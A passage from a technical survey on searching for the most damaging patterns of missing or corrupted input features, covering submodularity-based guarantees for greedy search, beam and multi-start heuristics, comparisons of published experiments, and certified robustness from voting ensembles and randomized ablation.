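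Ye and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, greedy or otherwise, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the worst error, even if the system is stable and every sensor takes the same effort to remove. They also cite an earlier example by other researchers in which greedy removal does arbitrarily badly against Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts values from nearby observations.

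Bai and Bilmes give a more extreme case, in which the evaluator can only measure the damage of one pattern at a time. With 24 features and a budget of 12, suppose that only one permitted pattern, a set of 12 features, does any damage, and that its damage is 0.5. Larger sets can do more damage, by amounts that make the whole function monotone and supermodular. There are 2,704,156 sets of 12 features, and no measurement within the budget gives any clue about which one is harmful, so the evaluator can only guess. Measuring larger sets does not help either, because their damage depends only on their size.

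Few real models are likely to give the search so little information. An evaluator can inspect a trained network's weights, and losing features usually does some harm before the last backup is lost. Still, the example shows that supermodularity alone is too weak an assumption to support any guarantee.

### Weaker guarantees

Between the theorem and these failures, there are guarantees that decline gradually as damage departs from submodularity. Bian and colleagues use two numbers. The submodularity ratio, written here as $\sigma$, compares separate removals with joint ones. It is the largest number for which

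$$\sum_{j\in B\setminus A}\big[D(A\cup\{j\}) - D(A)\big]\ \ge\ \sigma\,\big[D(A\cup B) - D(A)\big]$$

for every pair of sets $A$ and $B$. For monotone damage it lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when damage is submodular. A low value means that some set of features does far more damage together than its members do separately.

The curvature, $\kappa$, measures how much the damage added by losing a feature can fall as other features go missing. It is the smallest number such that this added damage is always at least $1-\kappa$ times what it was when fewer features were missing. If the curvature is zero, the added damage never falls, which means that damage is supermodular.

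For monotone damage, greedy search is sure to reach at least a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\kappa\sigma}\big)$$

of the worst damage. With $\sigma = \kappa = 1$ this is the usual 63 per cent. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$ it is 39 per cent, and as $\kappa$ approaches zero it becomes $\sigma$ itself. Bian and colleagues also construct functions on which greedy search does no better than their bound before they simplify it with the exponential, so nobody can improve the guarantee using these two numbers alone.

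Bai and Bilmes define a simpler measure for damage that is monotone and supermodular. Their supermodular curvature, written here as $\tau$, compares the damage each feature does when it is the first to go missing with the damage it adds when it is the last:

$$\tau = 1 - \min_{j}\ \frac{D(\{j\})}{D(V) - D(V\setminus\{j\})}$$

Greedy search then does at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of the worst possible damage. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a better fraction on the basis of $\tau$.

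For inputs P and Q, removing a alone does no damage. If b and c are already missing, removing a raises the total loss from 1 to 3. The ratio for a is therefore 0/2, so $\tau = 1$ and the guarantee is zero. The submodularity ratio is also zero, because removing either a or b alone does no damage, but removing both does damage of 2. Both guarantees would be zero for any value of $M$, so we can't use them to tell whether a search finds half the worst damage or a hundredth of it.

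The result is more useful for the two-valley forecast. Removing the plant North 2 adds 0.16 to the squared error if it goes first and 0.592 if it goes last. This is the smallest ratio of any plant, so $\tau$ is about 0.73 and greedy search is guaranteed to find at least 27 per cent of the worst damage. The submodularity ratio gives a higher guarantee of 53 per cent. It is 0.53 because the damages from removing the two southern plants separately add up to 0.41, while removing them together does 0.77. Greedy search found the worst pair, so both guarantees are far below what it achieved here.

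The measures differ greatly in how much computation they take. With 24 features, computing $\tau$ takes 50 loss measurements: one with everything present, 24 with one feature missing, 24 with only one feature left, and one with everything missing. But $\tau$ gives a guarantee only if damage is supermodular, which those measurements do not establish. The evaluator has to prove supermodularity from the structure of the model, as in the convexity argument for a linear classifier whose removable features all help.

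The submodularity ratio requires no such proof, but it covers every pair of sets, so computing it, like computing an exact Shapley value, could require the loss under every pattern. Sampling pairs is quicker, but if the sample misses the pair with the lowest ratio, the result will overstate the guarantee. Bian and colleagues also define a version that considers only the sets greedy search passes through. Computing it still requires comparing each of those sets with every set as large as the budget, including the unknown worst one.

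If damage is the sum of a monotone submodular part and a monotone supermodular part, Bai and Bilmes give a guarantee that depends on the curvature of each. With a curvature of 1 for the submodular part and 0.5 for the supermodular part, greedy search is guaranteed to find at least 39 per cent of the maximum damage. The evaluator needs to know the two parts separately, and some kinds of damage cannot be divided this way, such as damage of 0 for one missing feature, 1 for two, and 2 for three or more. An error rate could easily follow such a curve, since it may stay flat while redundant features remain, rise when they run out, and level off once the model's predictions are no better than chance.

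Cenacchi and colleagues, who rank groups of features and remove them in order, state that they do not assume submodularity. Most evaluators of complex models are in the same position. A guarantee of zero does not show that greedy search did badly, but it means they can rely only on the damage they measured.

### Models with a proof of submodularity

A few results establish submodularity for particular classifiers. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who replaces words with paraphrases to raise the score of a chosen class. The attacker may leave any word unchanged, so being allowed to alter more words can never lower the best score, and the objective is automatically monotone. Removal lacks this guarantee because a missing feature always takes its replacement value.

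Their first theorem concerns a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of text. For each filter, the network keeps the highest response from any window, and it then adds up these maximums with a weight for each. Lei and colleagues prove that the attacker's objective is submodular under these conditions:

- the windows do not overlap;
- the final weights are never negative;
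- no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response;
- the score omits dropout (random switching-off of units) and the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities.

Taking the maximum causes the diminishing returns. Once the attacker has raised a filter's response in one window, raising it in another helps only to the extent that the second response exceeds the first.

Removing words can instead make the damage supermodular. Suppose a filter responds with 5 to a word in each of two windows, and with 0 if the word is missing. Removing one word leaves the maximum at 5 because the other window still gives a 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. Taking the maximum made the attacker's replacements submodular, but here it makes the damage from removal supermodular. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the theorem to missing features without checking whether the replacements raise or lower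 the responses.

The second theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state. The state must be a single number, the weights on the state and on the output must be positive, and the activation function must never fall or grow steeper. ReLU fails the last condition because its output is flat and then rises. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attack in their experiments has 512 hidden units, so the theorem does not cover it.

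In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) measure how often a prediction changes when they redraw some features at random and keep the others fixed. They report that this probability is submodular when averaged over all inputs, but in general neither submodular nor supermodular for a single input.

The difference shows up in an alarm that sounds when at least one of two detectors is on. Each detector is on half the time, independently of the other. The table gives the chance that the alarm's output changes, first when software fills each gap with a random draw and then when it fills each gap with "off".

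| Missing detectors | Random draw, both detectors on | Random draw, average over inputs | "Off", average over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

When both detectors are on, each backs up the other, so the output can change only if both are lost. Averaged over all inputs, losing the first detector adds 1/4 to the damage and losing the second adds another 1/8, so the damage is submodular. When features are independent, the variation in a model's output divides into separate parts, one for each combination of features. Redrawing a set of features disturbs every part that involves any of them, just as removing a feature from the fraud detector disabled every rule that used it.

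Independence matters here because, if the two detectors always agreed, redrawing one based on the other's value would never change the redrawn detector, while redrawing both could change them. The damage would again be zero for the first removal and positive for the second.

The last column shows how much the replacement value matters. With the same alarm and data, filling gaps with "off" makes the first removal add 1/4 to the damage and the second add 1/2, so the damage is supermodular. Random draws sometimes switch a detector on, which changes the output on quiet days, when there was no redundancy. An evaluator can claim the 63 per cent guarantee for the rate of changed predictions if the features are independent and the software draws missing values at random from past records, but not if the software replaces them with zero.

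## Stronger heuristics and the measured gap to exact search

When nothing is known about how the damage from missing features combines, an evaluator can still search more thoroughly than greedy search without trying every pattern. The usual methods track several patterns at once, start from different features, or swap features at the end. They need extra model evaluations and have no guarantee of their own on an arbitrary model, so most of what we know about them comes from experiments.

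We can compare the search methods on an invented model with eight removable readings. Readings a and b back each other up, so losing only one of them does no damage, but losing both does 10 units of damage. Losing any of the other six, c to h, adds 1 unit whatever else is missing. With a budget of two removals, greedy search removes two of those six, for a total damage of 2.

### Beam search

Beam search with width $B$ keeps the $B$ most damaging patterns after each round, whereas greedy search keeps one. In the next round it extends each kept pattern by every feature still present, one at a time, pools the results and keeps the best $B$. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), which uses beam search to find small sets of features that explain a prediction, notes that one run also gives the best set found at each smaller size. These sets need not contain one another, unlike the patterns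 from a greedy run.

With $p$ features and a width of $B$, round $t$ tests at most $B(p-t+1)$ patterns. For 24 features, a budget of five and a width of 4, the total is at most 368 evaluations, compared with 110 for greedy search.

In the eight-reading model, a beam of width six fills up with c to h in the first round and drops both a and b. A beam of width seven has to keep one of them and then finds the worst pair. But every pair includes at least one of the seven kept readings, so this beam tests all 28 pairs, which is exhaustive search. In general, beam search is exact for a budget of two once its width reaches $p-1$.

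A wider beam can also do worse than a narrow one. Suppose the budget is three, and these are the most damaging patterns of each size:

| Features removed | Damage |
|---|---|
| X | 3 |
| W | 2 |
| W and U | 5 |
| W and V | 5 |
| X and Y | 4 |
| X, Y and Z | 10 |
| any other three | at most 6 |

Greedy search removes X, then Y, then Z, and finds the worst pattern. A beam search of width two keeps X and W after the first round. In the second round, the two pairs that contain W fill both places in the beam, so the search drops the pair X and Y and ends with damage of at most 6.

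*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) compares three widths on IEEE-CIS, a fraud-detection data set. The attacker alters features instead of removing them, and each change has a cost. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Beam width | Cost limit of 10 | Cost limit of 30 | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.32 | 56.57 | 68.20 |
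| 10 | 45.32 | 56.01 | 56.01 |
| 100 | 45.32 | 56.53 | 56.53 |

The study calls these rates close and recommends a width of one because it is fastest. The rates are close under the cost limit of 30, but without a limit the narrowest beam succeeds about 12 percentage points more often than the wider ones. Removing the limit did not raise the wider beams' success rates. They may have run out of time or steps before reaching the higher-cost changes, or they may have crowded out good patterns, as in the example above.

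### New starts and exchanges

Multi-start search runs greedy search several times, each with a different first removal, and keeps the most damaging result. In the eight-reading model, if a run removes a first, it removes b next and reaches a damage of 10. Each run continues regardless of how the others are doing, so a start that looks useless after one round still gets a second, whereas beam search would probably have dropped it.

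With 24 features and a budget of five, eight starts take 712 evaluations, because the runs share the first round and then need 86 each. The evaluator does not know which starts are useful. If the worst pattern depends on two readings that can substitute for each other, eight randomly chosen starts have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Another method improves a finished pattern by exchanging features. The evaluator restores one removed feature, removes another in its place, and measures the loss. After testing every exchange, the evaluator makes the one that raises the loss most, then repeats the process until no exchange raises it further. With 24 features and five of them missing, each round takes 5 × 19 = 95 evaluations.

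This corrects the earlier failure with inputs P and Q. Greedy search removed c and then a, for a total loss of 1, and exchanging c for b gives the worst-case loss of 2. It does not help in the eight-reading model. With c and d missing, exchanging either one for a or b lowers the damage from 2 to 1, so the search stops immediately. To improve, it would have to exchange both readings at once, and with 24 features and a budget of five there are 1,710 double exchanges to test.

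Combining the two methods works better. A random pair from the eight readings contains a or b in 13 of 28 cases, and one exchange then completes the damaging pair. Ten random starts would all miss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. With 22 readings like c instead of six, they would all miss it 17 per cent of the time.

### Saving evaluations

Lazy evaluation runs greedy search with fewer measurements. The evaluator keeps a list of features, sorted from highest to lowest by the damage each added when last measured. In each new round, they re-measure the top feature. If its new value is still at least as high as the next value on the list, they remove that feature without re-measuring the rest. Otherwise, they move it down the list and re-measure the new top feature.

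If damage is submodular, a feature's added damage cannot rise as more features go missing, so every old value on the list is an upper bound on the current one. Lazy evaluation then chooses the same features as ordinary greedy search, apart from ties. With 24 features and a budget of five, it takes between 28 and 110 evaluations.

When features are redundant, the old values may be too low. In the forecast from two valleys, removing North 1 raises the squared error by 0.36, and the next features on the list are South 1 at 0.25 and North 2 at 0.16. South 1 is still worth 0.25 when re-measured, so lazy evaluation removes South 1 without re-measuring North 2, which would now add 0.592. The final damage is 0.61 instead of 0.952.

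That is the same wrong answer a one-shot importance ranking gives. Lazy evaluation always matches that ranking when damage is supermodular, because the top feature's added damage cannot have fallen, so it stays at the top and the search removes features in the order set by the first round. An evaluator should therefore avoid lazy evaluation unless they have shown that damage is submodular, since its errors produce no warning.

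Using a shortlist is another way to save evaluations. In each round, a quick score, usually based on gradients, picks out $m$ promising features, and the evaluator measures the true loss for only those. Lei, Adibi and Hassani (2023) tested this in *Score-Based Methods for Discrete Optimization in Deep Learning* on point clouds, which describe a shape by a set of points on its surface. They deleted points from shapes of 1,024 points to make the classifier PointNet misidentify the shapes.

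Deleting 50 points by greedy search takes 49,975 evaluations per shape. Testing only a shortlist of 20 points in each round would take 1,000, plus one gradient calculation per round. A gradient describes the effect of small movements, not deletions, so Lei, Adibi and Hassani estimate the effect of moving each point to the middle of the shape. This approximates deletion because PointNet summarises a shape by taking maximums over its points, and a point in the middle has little effect on them.

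Greedy search reduced accuracy the most but took several orders of magnitude longer than ranking by the gradient score. Shortlists narrowed the accuracy gap between the two methods, though each increase in shortlist length helped less than the last. Shortlists of random points reduced accuracy less than ranking by the gradient score alone, so most of the benefit came from the score.

A shortlist omits any important feature that scores too low. A score based on the loss may be zero for both reading a and reading b if b can fully replace a, and the evaluator will then never test either. Cascioli and colleagues avoided this in their exact method by returning to the full set of features whenever the restricted search failed. Doing the same here would require the evaluator to measure every feature in an occasional round.

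The next table compares the methods for 24 features and a budget of five, at 10 milliseconds per pattern. It leaves out the initial measurement with every feature present.

| Method | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with a shortlist of 6 | 30, plus 5 rounds of scoring | 0.3 seconds, plus scoring |
| Greedy with lazy evaluation | 28 to 110 | 0.3 to 1.1 seconds |
| Greedy | 110 | 1.1 seconds |
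| Greedy, then two rounds of exchanges | 300 | 3 seconds |
| Beam of width 4 | up to 368 | 3.7 seconds |
| Greedy from eight starts | 712 | 7 seconds |
| Beam of width 32 | up to 2,316 | 23 seconds |
| Exhaustive | 55,454 | 9 minutes |

For a single shared pattern, an evaluator could run every method in the table except exhaustive search in under a minute and keep the most damaging result.

### Flip budgets on tables of data

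Cenacchi and colleagues made the largest comparison of greedy and exhaustive search on missing features. In 2,048 cases small enough for exhaustive search, from seven tabular data sets, they compared the exact flip budget with the number of removals on their greedy path. On larger cases they used beam search instead.

| Data set | Cases | Exact | Too high | Mean excess in groups | Beam found an earlier flip |
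|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 384 | 89.1% | 7.3% | 0.09 | 4.4% |
| Bank | 384 | 87.9% | 8.4% | 0.11 | 5.2% |
| Credit-G | 256 | 84.6% | 10.9% | 0.16 | 6.9% |
| Default | 256 | 86.2% | 9.8% | 0.14 | 6.3% |
| Electricity | 384 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.07 | 3.9% |
| HELOC | 256 | 83.4% | 12.3% | 0.18 | 7.7% |
| Covertype | 128 | 85.7% | 10.2% | 0.15 | 8.1% |
| Average | 2,048 in all | 86.9% | 9.2% | 0.13 | 6.1% |

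In 2.9 per cent of cases, some pair of groups changed the prediction, but the greedy path needed more than two groups to do so. The averages give each data set equal weight, although Cenacchi and colleagues describe them as rates across all 2,048 cases. Weighting each data set by its number of cases gives 87.4 per cent exact and 8.8 per cent too high.

A greedy path can never give a flip budget below the exact one, so every result must be either exact or too high, and the rates of these two outcomes should add up to 100 per cent. In the reported figures, they add up to 96.1 per cent on average and fall short of 100 on all seven data sets.

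On Adult, 10.9 per cent of the results are not listed as exact, but they can't all be overestimates. Each overestimate is too high by at least one whole group, so if they all were, the mean excess would be at least 0.109 groups, and the mean in the table is 0.09. The figures for Bank and Electricity conflict in the same way. Perhaps some cases in which neither search found a flip were left out of the count of matches, although the stated definition includes them. If the rate of overestimates is right, the greedy result was exact in 90.8 per cent of cases.

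The rates probably come from ranking the groups once, as in the published algorithm, although the text also describes removing the group with the largest loss of support "at each step". A search that re-scored the groups after each removal might have done better.

Cenacchi and colleagues write that when a stronger search finds a smaller set, their flip budget is "conservative". It is conservative only in that it does not exaggerate how fragile a prediction is. If a loan decision changes when two fields are missing but the audit reports that it takes four, the decision looks sturdier than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety check.

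The 6.1 per cent on larger cases probably underestimates how often the greedy path was wrong. Beam search can also miss the smallest set, and when both searches miss it, the comparison records no improvement.

### Attacks that greedy search never found

Greedy search did much worse in Si and Zhang's *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, which tested it on software that infers a program from examples. Their attacker replaces the outputs of some examples instead of removing features. For instance, a user might give the examples "Ada Lovelace" → "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" → "Grace" to teach the software to extract the first word. If an attacker changes the second output to "Hopper", then "first word" and "second word" each fit one example, and the software may choose the wrong program.

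In the controlled tasks, the correct program and a rival give different outputs on one, two or three of the examples. Each row of the table covers 30 tasks, and a search succeeded on either all of them or none. The last column gives the number of corrupted sets available to exact search.

| Examples on which the programs differ | Changes allowed | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam of width 32 | Corrupted sets |
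|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all | all | all | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | none | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | all | none | all | 153 |
| 3 | 1 | none | none | none | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | all | none | all | 210 |

The software picks the program that contradicts the fewest examples. Suppose the correct program and a rival differ on three examples. At first the correct program contradicts none and the rival contradicts three. If the attacker changes one of those three outputs to match the rival, the correct program contradicts one example and the rival contradicts two, so the software still returns the correct program. After a second such change, the correct program contradicts two and the rival contradicts one, so the software returns the rival.

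Greedy search scores each change by the errors of the program that the software returns. After any single change, the software still returns the correct program, so every first change scores zero, and the scores give no basis for choosing one that helps the rival.

Bad luck in breaking ties is unlikely to explain why greedy search failed on all 60 tasks. Each example had three possible replacement outputs. If one of the three suited the rival, a random first move would have been useful in one task out of nine when the programs differed on two examples, and in one out of seven when they differed on three. The chance of no success in 60 tasks would then be about 3 in 10,000. More probably, the search stopped when no change gave an immediate gain, or it followed a fixed rule that happened to pick a useless change.

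A more informative score, such as how many more examples the rival contradicts than the correct program does, could lead greedy search off the plateau. In the task above, the first useful change reduces this difference from three to one, so the search would make that change. Using a classifier's margin instead of its predicted class has the same advantage.

Beam search succeeded here without having to discard any single changes, since there were only 18 or 21 possible ones and the beam had room for 32. If it used the same replacement outputs as exact search, it then tested every pair. The experiment therefore shows that searching all pairs works, but it doesn't test how a beam performs when it has to discard patterns.

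Plateaus can last longer than one step. On SyGuS, a public set of string-editing tasks, with three examples per task, exact search over a limited pool found a successful single change in 1 of 79 tasks and a successful pair of changes in all 79. When Si and Zhang supplied five examples, no pair of changes worked in any of the 66 tasks they tested, but three changes worked in all 66, so testing only budgets of one and two would have revealed no weakness.

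### Removing neighbouring cells

In *CohortHijack*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) tested software that labels biological cells by type. The software first classifies each cell from its gene activity, then adjusts the label using the 25 most similar cells in the same batch. The attacker removes other cells from the batch until the target cell's label changes, without altering the target itself.

The search methods treated cells in groups of three. The table gives the share of targets whose label changed under each of two types of classifier in Paul15, one of the study's two data sets. The first three methods remove up to 5 per cent of the batch by a fixed rule instead of searching.

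| Method | Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 1.63% | 1.37% |
| Most similar cells | 11.33% | 9.33% |
| Cells with the same label | 17.39% | 15.00% |
| Greedy search | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Beam search | 19.33% | 15.67% |
| Multi-start search | 24.33% | 19.67% |

Each classifier had 300 targets. With the support vector machine, beam search changed 58 labels and greedy search changed 54, a difference too small to show that beam search is better. Greedy search did little better than removing cells with the same label, and on logistic regression it did worse. When the searches with several starts or a beam succeeded, they typically needed to remove only about 1 per cent of the cells.

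Multi-start search was clearly ahead, but it could test many more patterns. Its eight runs, each with up to 40 groups to choose from and up to 16 steps, allowed up to 4,160 evaluations per target. The beam kept up to four patterns at each step and tried at most ten groups for each, so it could make only 610 evaluations over the same number of steps. Each new start also shuffled the cells into different groups of three, so the search could try combinations that a single grouping would rule out. The result is a good reason to try several starts, but it does not show that they use each evaluation better than a beam does.

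Vashagh and Vashagh also report that greedy search changed fewer labels when they gave it more cells to choose from and a larger budget. An exact search could not do worse in this way, because it can always ignore the extra cells. Greedy search may pick one of them and change fewer labels as a result. For example, with inputs P and Q, it finds the worst pair if a and b are the only removable features, but misses that pair once c is also available.

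### Deleting words

Experiments on text are closer to the problem of missing features, because the attacker deletes words rather than replacing them. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah look for an order of deleting all the words in a film review that makes the model's confidence fall as early as possible. Their main score is the average fall in confidence over the whole sequence of deletions.

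Ranking features once, by the effect of deleting each one alone, scored 0.509. Greedy search, which is beam search with a width of one, scored 0.717, and a beam of width 100 scored 0.740. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from re-scoring after each deletion. Greedy search took 0.38 seconds per review, and the width-100 beam took 4.37 seconds.

Zhou and Shah also counted how many deletions it took to change the predicted class. The one-shot ranking had to delete 40.6 per cent of the words on average, and the beam's order needed 25.2 per cent. The ranking therefore overstated the flip budget by a factor of at least 1.6, a much larger error than on the tabular cases. When only one word could be deleted, the ranking did slightly better than the beam, changing 26.4 per cent of predictions against 25.0 per cent, because testing the effect of deleting each word on its own is exhaustive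 search for a budget of one.

These scores may overstate how well narrow beams perform for an evaluator who only wants the worst set of a given size, such as five words. One order has to serve every budget, although the worst sets for different budgets need not be nested. The search also aimed to find words that preserve the prediction when only they remain.

We don't know how close the best of these orders came to the optimum, but an evaluator could feasibly find out for a sample of reviews. The reviews averaged 19 words, which Zhou and Shah say makes exhaustive search impossible. Nineteen words have about $10^{17}$ orders, but the score depends only on which words are missing at each point, and there are only 524,288 subsets of 19 words. An evaluator could measure every subset and then find the best order by dynamic programming. The width-one search needed about 380 model runs in 0.38 seconds,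 so at that speed this would take roughly nine minutes for a review of average length.

Hase, Xie and Bansal compared search methods in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, giving each the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per text. The most successful method started from ten random patterns, proposed random exchanges in each, and kept an exchange only if it improved the result.

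The table shows the fall in the model's confidence, in percentage points, averaged over deleting 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. LIME serves here as a one-shot ranking. The beam search had a width of three and used gradients to choose which words to exchange.

| Data set | LIME | Gradient-guided beam | Random patterns | Ten starts with exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 73.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
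| BoolQ | 52.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 30.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

On every data set, beam search did worse than picking patterns at random and keeping the best. This is probably due more to the gradients, which poorly predict the effect of deleting a word, than to the beam search itself. The ten-start search scored highest on every data set, but its lead over LIME on MultiRC is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. When the models' training included texts with missing words, LIME scored higher on MultiRC.

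Ordinary greedy search was not among the methods. On a passage of 300 words, measuring every remaining word in each round would take 897 runs for the first three deletions, leaving too few of the 1,000 allowed runs for a fourth. With 24 features and a budget of five, 1,000 runs would be enough for a full greedy search and nine rounds of exchanges. The ranking of methods under a fixed number of runs therefore depends heavily on the number of features.

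### Recent tests with several kinds of input

*Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) compares beam search with one-shot ranking on multimodal hospital records, which contain both vital signs and written notes. The task is to keep a few pieces of evidence from which a model can still predict whether the patient will die.

When the search could keep only one piece of evidence, beam search reproduced the full model's prediction with an error 11 per cent lower than ranking did. A single piece involves no combinations, so the gain must come from testing candidates on the model's actual output instead of relying on their scores. The result therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that searching over combinations matters most when the budget is small. The study's claim that the gap narrows at larger budgets is also hard to reconcile with another of its tests, where ranking doubled the error with five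 pieces.

*Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion* (2026) tests only random patterns of missing modalities, dropping each one independently with a probability of 10 to 40 per cent and restoring one if all would be lost. With four modalities and a probability of 10 per cent, a given pair and nothing else goes missing in fewer than 1 in 100 examples, so a pair whose loss ruins the model hardly affects the average. Only 15 patterns leave at least one of the four in place, so an evaluator could test them all without a heuristic.

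Greedy search does well when submodularity holds. *Retrieve What's Missing* (2026) describes a video generator that picks two earlier frames to cover as much as possible of the scene it must draw. Overlapping frames add less than separate ones, so coverage is submodular, which guarantees greedy search at least 75 per cent of the best coverage. It reached 94.2 per cent on average and took 0.53 milliseconds, compared with 2.33 for exact search. This result is weak evidence about an adversary who removes frames, because removing one of two overlapping frames makes removing the other more damaging.

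### Why the measured gaps differ so much

Much of the disagreement between the tabular study and the program-synthesis study comes from differences in which cases they included. If removing one group can change a prediction, removing the group that lowers the original class's margin most will change it, so a ranking by margin always finds a flip budget of one. The ranking is also right whenever no set within the search depth changes the prediction. These easy cases count as successes for the ranking even if it is poor at finding combinations.

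Cenacchi and colleagues do not report how many of their 2,048 cases were of this kind. If 70 per cent were, all the overestimates would fall in the other 30 per cent, and the ranking would be wrong in nearly a third of those. The tasks on which greedy search failed completely had no easy cases, because they were designed to require two changes. So a method can have a low error rate over a mixed set of inputs and still fail often on the inputs that depend on backups.

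The high success rates of simple methods in attacks on text or fraud detectors may not carry over to missing features. An attacker who can choose new values may find several ways to cause the same error, so the choice of features matters less. When the replacement values are fixed, a search that picks the wrong features cannot compensate by changing the values.

Most of these experiments compare heuristics only with each other. A beam search and a greedy search can find equally damaging patterns that are both far from the worst one, as they would in the eight-reading model with a beam of width six. An evaluator can check for this on their own model when the budget is small. With 24 features and a budget of three, exhaustive search over 10,000 inputs takes 23 seconds at the earlier rate and gives the exact flip budget of every input that changes class within three removals. The useful figure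 is how often the heuristic finds that exact budget for inputs that need two or three removals. Even a perfect score on those inputs doesn't show how the heuristic performs at a budget of ten, where groups of four or more readings may substitute for each other.

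## Certified limits on the damage

Even when greedy search finds little damage, a pattern it never measured may remove a feature together with its only backup. Restarting from other features or widening the beam covers more patterns but usually leaves most untested.

A certificate puts an upper bound on the damage by proving that no pattern of missing features within a given budget can exceed it. Exhaustive search and exact solvers can provide this proof, but they may take too long on a large model. Voting ensembles are much easier to certify because their designer can limit how many votes each feature influences.

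### One block of features for each voter

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes feature partition aggregation, which divides the features into blocks that do not overlap and trains a separate model on each block. Each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Changing a feature can alter only the vote of the one model that uses it.

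Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3 for class A over class B. In the worst case, each changed feature makes one of A's supporters vote for B, so the lead shrinks by two. One change leaves 7 to 4 and two changes leave 6 to 5, but a third could put B ahead. The prediction therefore tolerates any two changed features, and its flip budget is at least three. In general, if the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the ensemble tolerates

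$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The true flip budget may be higher than this suggests, because two changed features in the same block still alter only one vote.

This certificate covers arbitrary corruption, including the removal of features with any replacement value, because the proof does not depend on the value a changed feature takes. The certificate holds even if the same features were wrong throughout the training data, as they might be with a badly installed sensor.

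An ensemble can tolerate more missing features if each model abstains whenever part of its block is missing. Each removal then takes at most one vote from the winning class and gives none to the other. If the vote starts at 8 to 3, four removals leave at least 4 to 3, so the ensemble tolerates four missing features instead of two, though this guarantee does not cover corrupted features.

Readings that share a communication link should all go to the same model. Otherwise, one broken link can alter several votes.

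For numerical forecasts, Hammoudeh and Lowd take the median of the models' outputs. Suppose 8 of 11 models forecast 70 megawatts or less. The median stays at or below 70 as long as at least six of them do, so changing any two readings cannot push it higher. A similar count gives a lower limit.

With more than two classes, votes for minor classes can be wasted. If 11 models give A five votes, B four and C two, A leads by only one vote, so the prediction tolerates no changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd also test a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. If both of C's supporters prefer A to B, A wins the run-off by 7 to 4. The prediction then tolerates one change if ties go to the class listed first. Pushing A out of the top two would take at least two changes.

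### Votes from random subsets of features

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, run a single model many times. For each run, they keep a random subset of $k$ of the $d$ features and replace the rest with a marker that means "no information". The final prediction is the class the model outputs most often.

If an attacker changes $m$ features, a subset that contains none of them gives the model exactly the same input as before. Only the other subsets can change their votes, and their share is

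$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-m}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

No class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the votes. A class with a share $p$ therefore keeps its majority if $p - \Delta > 1/2$. This certificate also covers arbitrary corruption, because changing a feature has no effect on the subsets that leave it out.

For missing features alone, a smaller majority is enough if the software detects the gaps and draws subsets only from the features present. Even if every subset containing a missing feature had voted for the winner, the winner's share of the remaining subsets would be at least $(p-\Delta)/(1-\Delta)$, which is more than half when $p > 1/2 + \Delta/2$. The table gives both thresholds for 24 features and subsets of four.

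| Features changed or missing | Subsets that avoid them all | Share needed against any corruption | Share needed against detected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | over 66.7% | over 58.3% |
| 2 | 68.8% | over 81.2% | over 65.6% |
| 3 | 56.3% | over 93.7% | over 71.8% |
| 4 | 45.6% | impossible | over 77.2% |

An evaluator could run all 10,626 subsets of four features and know $p$ exactly. But exhaustive search over removals of up to three features takes 2,325 runs and works on any model. With so few features, random subsets are worth using mainly to protect against false values.

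An image has far too many subsets to test them all, so Levine and Feizi sample 10,000 and calculate a lower confidence limit for $p$. Each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence, which means up to one in 20 could be wrong on average. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible subsets, which a deployed system can only estimate.

The last column below gives the median certificate, counting misclassified images as failures. At least half of all test images were both classified correctly and certified against that many changed pixels.

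| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an unprotected network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the model more accurate but also makes each subset more likely to contain a changed pixel. With 100 pixels kept on MNIST, accuracy rises to 98.75 per cent and the median certificate falls to four pixels. The marker for hidden pixels matters less. When Levine and Feizi marked them with the average grey value instead of a special code, the median certificate fell by one pixel on MNIST and stayed the same on CIFAR-10.

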